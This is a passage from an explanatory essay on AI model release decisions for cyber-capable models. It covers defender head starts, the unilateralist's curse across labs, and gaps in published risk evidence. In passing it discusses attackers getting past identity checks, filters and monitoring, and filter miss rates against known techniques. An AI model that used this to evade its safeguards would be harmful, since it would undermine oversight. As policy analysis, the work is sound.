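| Write an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test the patch | 29% | 37% |

A step with a 25 per cent chance of being finished each week takes four weeks on average, and adding the averages for each step gives the expected total time. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about seven weeks to prepare an exploit and the defender needs about ten to ship a patch. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, it needs nearly twelve weeks. On average, the patch therefore ships before the exploit is ready if defenders get the model first, but not if everyone gets it at once.

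The laboratory maximises U = u − cℓ, where u is the defender's welfare, c is the loss from each week's delay and ℓ is the number of weeks it withholds the model from the attacker. For Mythos Preview, the best head start for the defender is 24 weeks, which reduces the calculated frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. When the researchers varied the estimates at random for four successive model releases, some head start was better than none in 80 to 95 per cent of cases.

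Before any public release of Mythos Preview, Mozilla reportedly used it to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. This is evidence that early-access programmes like Anthropic's Project Glasswing can help, but it doesn't establish how long a head start should last.

Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play a panel of five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and estimate the weekly chances from test results and system cards. Five versions of one model are likely to make many of the same mistakes. The researchers measured uncertainty by how much the panel disagreed, so the figure of 80 to 95 per cent may reflect too much confidence.

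The assumed cost of delay has even weaker support. No public data exist on it, so the researchers tried a range of values and chose one at which a limited head start is best. A higher cost would shorten the 24 weeks. The figure also covers only the laboratory's own cost, not the cost to ordinary customers who go without the model while they wait.

The paper also assumes that the attacker can't get a comparable new model during the head start. Commey's formula allows for the attacker getting one. With its central figures, selected defenders have only a 58 per cent chance of putting protection in place within 168 days and before sophisticated attackers find a substitute. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, even a year's head start works only 11 per cent of the time.

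### When any one company can release

All three papers consider one laboratory's choice, but several companies may develop similar models and decide separately. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that separate decisions can lead to too many harmful actions, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse, even if everyone involved cares only about the common good. Each person or organisation makes some error in judging an action's value, so if any of them can act alone, the action is taken whenever the most optimistic one favours it.

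Suppose a release would do more harm than good, and five companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 per cent. With ten companies, it would be 65 per cent. The general formula is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is each company's chance of error and N is the number of companies. Making companies pay for all the harm they cause wouldn't remove this problem, because it comes from honest mistakes.

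One remedy is for each company to demand stronger evidence when more companies could act. In one of the paper's examples, each of four deciders should go ahead only if its estimate of the value exceeds zero by at least one standard deviation of its usual error. Companies could also pool their judgments. If a release needed a majority of the five, at least three would have to make the same mistake, which has about a 0.9 per cent chance of happening.

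Vetoes create the opposite problem. If five bodies can each block a release, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good one, the chance that a good release will be blocked is also 41 per cent. Adding vetoes therefore doesn't always improve decisions.

The 41 per cent figure is right only if the companies' errors are independent, and they probably aren't, because the companies use many of the same tests and sometimes the same outside assessors. A commenter on the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* compares this to a population that takes its opinions from one guru, whose agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. If all five companies relied on one faulty test and were always right or wrong together, the chance of a bad release would fall from 41 to 10 per cent. But a majority vote would also fail 10 per cent of the time, so it would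 be no safer than letting each company decide for itself.

The post argues that needless inaction is the bigger danger. People already face strong pressure to conform, and many who defied it, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who championed handwashing, did a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle, since mavericks often started what people now regard as progress. This is a good objection to a general rule of conformity, but it is less convincing for AI companies, because revenue and competition push them towards release.

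Wrongly withholding a beneficial model matters most when only one company has it. If five companies had the model and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly withholding it, the chance that all five would do so would be 1 in 100,000. If a company well ahead of its competitors made the same mistake, the public would lose the benefits until another company caught up.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that institutions often catch mistakes later. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite doubts about side effects, because years of trials will follow. Armstrong thought the curse was most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI would fit all three descriptions. Hosted models now have some checks after release, but published weights have far fewer, so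 the case for waiting for others to agree is strongest for published weights.

### What companies publish and what they keep

Companies mostly publish test results and rate the risk in words. They rarely estimate how many people a release would harm or help, or by how much. Anthropic's August estimate for new biological weapons comes close, but it covers only the harms. Anterola and colleagues also considered biological attacks and found too little evidence to support a figure.

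OpenAI has published some of the evidence that Commey's memorandum would need. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI compared the model with its own best closed model and with competitors' open models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the closed model on practical biological knowledge, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. These comparisons help estimate marginal risk, but they don't show which people would gain a dangerous ability or how many would use it.

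Companies could supply several of the missing inputs, while others would have to come from elsewhere.

| Missing input | Why it matters | Who is best placed to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| How often attackers get past identity checks, filters and monitoring | Sets the exposure factors | The company |
| How often safeguards block legitimate security work, and how long an exception takes | Measures what defenders lose | The company and its customers |
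| What each week of delay costs the company | Affects the length of a head start | The company |
| How long it takes defenders to turn access into installed protection | Determines whether a head start works | Defenders and software makers |
| How long attackers need to find another model | Determines what a restriction achieves | Nobody fully, though intelligence agencies may know part of it |

Public evidence on the last question is indirect. Commey cites July 2026 tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the leading models with published weights were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But attackers may need more time to put such a model to use, or may steal a better one sooner. Defenders can also download the models with published weights.

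The figures that companies publish can't simply fill the gaps, because the 1.5 per cent exposure limit concerns the share of real harm that remains, and an attacker who fails with one request or technique can try another. Astra didn't refuse 8.5 per cent of hacking requests in OpenAI's test, and the new filter for Fable 5 misses less than 1 per cent of attempts with one known technique, but neither figure shows whether the model meets the limit.

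A precise estimate can also look more certain than it is. The researchers report a total of $67.90 billion, but their two ways of estimating how often an attack on a company network succeeds give 60 per cent and 8.4 per cent. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of danger. They also find no agreed way to add financial losses to deaths, discrimination or lost trust. If a company released a model because its dollar total was low, the total might be low only because it left out the harms that are hardest to price.

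Even a good estimate needs a safety margin. A company with a central estimate of $0.9 billion in harm would pass a limit of $1 billion. But with the same uncertainty about the cost of cybercrime as in Anterola and colleagues' table, the harm could be anywhere from $0.18 billion to $1.8 billion. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies should allow for weak tests, later improvements in a model and safeguards that fail, but Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often apply their thresholds without any such margin.
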